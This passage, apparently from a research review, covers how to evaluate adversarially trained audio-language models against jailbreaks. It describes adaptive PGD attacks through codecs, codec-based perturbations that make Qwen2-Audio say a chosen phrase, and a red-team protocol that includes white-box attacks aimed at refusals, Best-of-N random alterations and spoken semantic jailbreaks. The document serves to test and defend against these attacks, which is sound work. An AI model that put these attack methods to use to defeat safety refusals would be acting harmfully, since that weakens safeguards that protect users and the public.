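The adaptive attack did worse than ordinary PGD, even though it took the codec into account and could change the audio five times as much, so its low error rate is weak evidence for the defence. At a budget of 0.005, it caused an error rate of about 7%, compared with 5.25% on clean speech without a codec. Ordinary PGD caused error rates of 9% to 11% at a budget of 0.001, and every perturbation allowed at 0.001 is also allowed at 0.005. The adaptive test used only half of the recordings, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two attacks don't overlap for any of the codecs.

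This shows two of the warning signs, since a less informed attack with a smaller budget did more damage. Prescott and colleagues also found that the first adaptive attack had changed its own loss only modestly. The same attack had worked much better against MP3 compression, where it caused an error rate of 59.15% at 0.005, so an attack that is strong against one defence can be weak against another.

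Prescott and colleagues' second adaptive attack approximated the choice of codebook entries with a smooth function, which gave it more useful gradients. They plot its results but don't give the numbers. At 0.005 it generally caused the highest error rates of the three attacks, with the largest increases when the codec used few or a medium number of codebooks. A medium number had seemed best under ordinary PGD, but this advantage largely disappeared under the second attack, so a developer who had used PGD to choose the setting would have gained little against it. They didn't tune the second attack for each codec, so a stronger one may exist.

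#### An attack that survives compression

In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2-Audio produce a chosen phrase after the audio had passed through Opus, a codec common in internet calls. They compared two attacks on 50 recordings of banking requests. Both attacks took the compression into account, but one changed the waveform while the other changed the internal vectors of a neural codec, which then generated the new recording.

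The waveform attack succeeded on 22% to 26% of the recordings, depending on the amount of compression, and the codec-based attack on 80% to 88%. Both perturbations were loud, with a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 5.8 dB. A tester who tried only the waveform attack could have called the test adaptive and still greatly underestimated how vulnerable the system was.

The results also depended on the codec and the model. When AAC replaced Opus, the codec-based attack succeeded on one recording in 50 against Qwen2-Audio, but still succeeded on 54% to 66% against Qwen2.5-Omni. Perturbations computed on one model didn't work on the others, so testing with replayed recordings would not have revealed this weakness either. The study measured whether the model produced the attacker's phrase, not whether it answered a request it should refuse.

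Results for trained models can be just as misleading. In the TransferBreaker experiments on Polish speech, the defence that did best against replayed perturbations did worst against an attacker who had the trained model's weights.

### A protocol for an adversarially trained audio model

Carlini and colleagues wrote their checklist mainly with image classifiers in mind, and they warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item. The protocol below adapts their advice to an audio-language model that should refuse harmful requests. The tester should assume the attacker knows how the developer trained the model.

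1. Attack the final weights. The gradients should pass through the whole system, including any noise removal or compression. The tester should also replay perturbations computed on the model before adversarial training. If these work better than the white-box attack, the white-box attack needs fixing.

2. Vary the budget, the number of steps and the starting point. The tester should raise the budget until nearly every attack succeeds, and double the number of steps until success stops rising. A request counts as jailbroken if any run succeeds within the budget. Suppose one run jailbreaks requests 1 to 20 out of 66, and another jailbreaks requests 15 to 34. Each run alone leaves a safety rate of 70%, but together they lower it to 48%.

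3. Aim the loss at the refusal. In the Amazon experiment, the attacks in both training and testing pushed the model to begin with an agreement. Training might make "Sure" very unlikely while leaving "In the last scene" fairly likely. A second attack should therefore lower the probability of the refusal itself, whatever the model produces instead. Some of the results will be gibberish, so only relevant harmful answers should count.

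4. Go outside the training budget. This includes louder noise, sounds placed before the speech, and speech rebuilt from altered features. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training doesn't transfer across threat models. The tester should report these results separately, because an attack outside the stated budget doesn't disprove a claim about attacks within it.

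5. Repeat random alterations, as Best-of-N does. The tester should give the success rate after 1, 20, 200 and more tries per request. Random tests can't replace the white-box attack, however. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion.

6. Include spoken semantic jailbreaks. Some should use wordings that the developer hasn't seen, and people should be free to invent their own. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time.

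7. Run controls. These should include a copy of the model trained on the same data without perturbations, clean harmful requests, and harmless requests in the same voices with and without noise. The noise defence shows why the last of these matters. Peri and colleagues describe its effect on usefulness as minimal, but noise at 30 dB lowered the helpfulness of their FLAN-T5 model from 42% to 30%, and that of one Mistral model from 81% to 69%. They don't report helpfulness at 24 dB, the level they used in the adaptive test.

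8. Check the judge against human labels, separately for each model.

9. Give a confidence interval for every rate, and repeat the training at least a few times to see how much the result varies.

With the unlimited budget in step 2, an attacker can always make a classifier give a wrong answer by replacing the input, but a language model might refuse a harmful request in any form. A semantic jailbreak can show that a successful recording exists. If a spoken story makes the model answer the request, an attacker with an unlimited budget could turn the original recording into that story, so a gradient attack that fails on the request has missed a known solution.

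The white-box part of the protocol requires a reasonable amount of computation. With 500 requests, four budgets, five starting points and 500 steps per run, the attack takes 5 million steps, compared with the 16.5 million attack steps used in training the larger Amazon model.

#### Mistakes by the judge

Repeated attacks give an automatic judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly marks one refusal in 1,000 as a harmful answer. If its errors are independent and each request is tried 200 times, it will record at least one false success for 18% of requests, even if the model refuses every time. Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the flagged responses from their Best-of-N attack by hand, and Nasr and colleagues did the same with their successful attacks.

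Judges miss harmful answers too, and a small set of human labels shows only roughly how often. On 100 labelled responses, the judge in the Amazon experiment caught 65% of the unsafe ones. If 40 of the 100 were unsafe, that figure would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Peri and colleagues tried several instructions for their judge and chose those that made its verdicts agree well with 100 human labels, with an F1 score above 80%. Because they used the same labels to choose the instructions and measure agreement, the score is probably somewhat too high. A second set of labels would give a fairer estimate.

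### How many requests the test needs

If a model gives safe responses to a share $p$ of $n$ independent requests, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a safety rate of 70%, this gives a margin of 11 percentage points with 66 requests and 4 points with 500. The margin for the difference between two models is larger. If both have safety rates near 70% and the results are independent, it is about 16 points with 66 requests each and 6 points with 500. A test the size of the Amazon study could therefore easily miss a 10-point improvement.

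The formula doesn't work when there are no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose a model refuses all $n$ harmful requests. The 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is then

$$1-0.05^{1/n},$$

which is 4.4% for 66 requests and 0.6% for 500. The Amazon model's perfect score on clean requests is therefore compatible with a failure rate of several per cent.

Recording the same request in several voices provides less information than recording new requests. The SPIRIT experiment tested 246 requests in three voices each, for 738 recordings. If all three voices always gave the same result for a request, the test would be only as informative as 246 independent recordings, and the margin of error for a rate near 70% would be 5.7 percentage points instead of 3.3. The tester can account for similar results across voices by resampling whole requests, with all their voices, when computing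 the confidence interval.

### The earlier cases against the protocol

The table applies the main steps of the protocol to the earlier cases. The fourth case is an image study because no equivalent jailbreak test exists for a speech encoder.

| Case | Attack on the final weights | Several budgets | Attacks unlike those in training | Many random tries | Spoken semantic jailbreaks | Harmless or clean inputs |
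|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained recognizers (Pizzi and colleagues) | yes | loudness measured | yes | two examples | does not apply | clean and noisy speech |
| Refusal training under attack (Alexos and colleagues) | yes | step sizes only | none reported | none reported | none reported | no harmless requests |
| Adversarially trained Whisper (Liao and colleagues) | no | one setting per attack | yes, rebuilt speech | none reported | does not apply | clean speech |
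| Stable image encoder (Schlarmann and colleagues) | yes | yes | larger budgets | none reported | does not apply | captions and questions |
| Refusal training on random alterations | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Refusal training on spoken dialogues (Yang and colleagues) | none reported | none reported | yes, two kinds | none reported | yes | overlapping speech only |

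Pizzi and colleagues' test is the most complete for its purpose, measuring both how often the attack succeeded and how loud the perturbation had to be. It is also the test in which the defence did worst.

Liao and colleagues have the opposite problem. They tried a wide range of attacks, but computed them on other versions of Whisper.

The easiest missing test for the Amazon model is to ask it harmless questions in the same synthetic voices. This needs no attack, and a high refusal rate would change how we interpret the 71.2% safety rate more than any new perturbation could. The next test should be a white-box attack aimed at the refusal.
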